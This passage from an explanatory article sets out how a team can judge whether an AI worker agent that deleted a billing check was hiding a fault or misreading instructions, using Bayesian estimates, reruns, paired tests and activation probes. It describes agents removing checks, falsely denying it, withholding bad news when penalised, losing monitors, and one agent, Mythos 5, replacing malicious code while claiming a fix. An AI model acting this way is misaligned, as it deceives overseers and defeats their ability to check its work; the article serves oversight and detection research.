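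Imagine 1,000 cases like this one. In 50 of them the worker is concealing the deletion, and 45 of those workers send the message. In the other 950 the worker has misread its instructions, and 570 of those send it too. The message therefore comes from a concealing worker in 45 cases out of 615:

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 7.3%

The message raises the chance of concealment only from 5% to about 7%. A dishonest agent would very probably have sent it, but it is only 1.5 times as likely under concealment as under a misreading. It would take eight independent messages of this kind to make concealment the more likely explanation. Eight progress reports from the same worker wouldn't be enough, because they would probably all repeat the same summary.

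The 5% is an assumption. A team whose past audits had found concealment in 20% of such cases should start from 20%, and the message would raise that estimate to 27%. Agents are prone to the same error as people. In Anthropic's three-language experiment, they mistook the effects of contradictory orders for deliberate obstruction.

A false denial is usually better evidence of concealment. Suppose the team asks the worker whether it removed the check, and it says no. If a concealing worker would deny it 80% of the time and a mistaken one 10% of the time, the chance of concealment rises from 7% to about 39%. But the worker may no longer have the deletion in its context, or one of its subagents may have removed the check. If that raises a mistaken worker's chance of denying it to 40%, the chance of concealment is only about 14%. The team should therefore find out what was in the worker's context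 when it answered.

Messages are much stronger evidence of intent when they contradict what the agent is doing at the time. After someone identified Mythos 5's code as malicious, the agent publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while replacing the code with another malicious version. An agent that had only misread an instruction would almost never do this.

### Telling concealment from a misreading

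The most useful next step is to replay the billing port from just before the deletion. Both explanations predict frequent deletions in an unchanged replay, so the team has to make a change for which the two explanations predict different results.

A rerun could give the worker the person's original instruction to keep the nightly comparison instead of the planner's vaguer one. A worker that had only misread its instructions should then nearly always keep the comparison. Suppose such a worker would still delete it in 5% of runs, while a worker determined to hide a fault would delete it in 60%. If the worker deletes the comparison in the first rerun, the chance that it was hiding a fault rises from 7% to about 49%, and if it does so again in a second, to about 92%. If it keeps the comparison in the first rerun, the chance falls to about 3%. Two short reruns could therefore provide much stronger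 evidence of intent than another hundred pages of messages.

Those percentages hold only if concealment and misreading are the only possibilities. A worker might also understand the instruction, think it foolish and ignore it, without trying to hide anything. To distinguish this from concealment, the team needs to know whether the worker reports the deletion less often when reporting it has negative consequences.

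A paired test can measure whether a worker withholds bad news. It uses two versions of the task that are as similar as possible. In one, workers may remove a check as long as they list it in their report. In the other, a port with a missing check counts as a failure. The test compares only the runs in which the worker deleted the check. If the worker reported 18 of 20 deletions when they were allowed but only 6 of 20 when they counted as failures, it was very probably withholding bad news. A drop from 18 to 16 could easily be chance.

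The stricter version also reminds the worker that checks matter, and that reminder alone could change the number of reported deletions. A third version could include an equally prominent reminder but no penalty. If the number changes just as much with that version, the reminder rather than the penalty explains the result.

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI plans experiments of this kind to learn whether its agents fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to avoid it. It intends to use paired tests, have agents continue repeatedly from the same point, and examine the models' internal activations. In October it said it had no satisfying explanation yet. In one useful pair of tests, agents would copy the same code with either a monitor or an equally inconvenient component unrelated to oversight. If they lost both equally often, careless copying would be the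 likelier explanation.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, for example by showing it cases where a model is known to have withheld something and cases where it made an honest mistake. They then apply the probe to the case in question. Because the probe doesn't depend on what the model wrote, it might detect an influence missing from the reasoning text.

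A probe can also learn the wrong pattern. If most of its examples of concealment involve deleted files, it may learn only to recognise deletions, so researchers have to test it on honest deletions too. Even a good probe would rarely be enough on its own to establish concealment. If it flagged 90% of concealing workers and 10% of honest ones, a flag would raise the chance of concealment in the billing port from 7% to about 42%. Most companies also can't use this method on the leading closed models, because they have no access to the models' internal workings. They can still run replays and paired tests, as long as the developer still offers the same version of the model.

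The team should restore the nightly check before running these experiments, because the port needs it whatever the worker intended. The experiments help the team decide what to do about the worker's other reports. If concealment remains unlikely, the team can correct the planner's instruction and look for other checks that workers might have removed because of the same wording. If two replays have raised the chance of concealment to 92%, the team should verify everything that worker reported, using the code and tool calls rather than the worker's own account.
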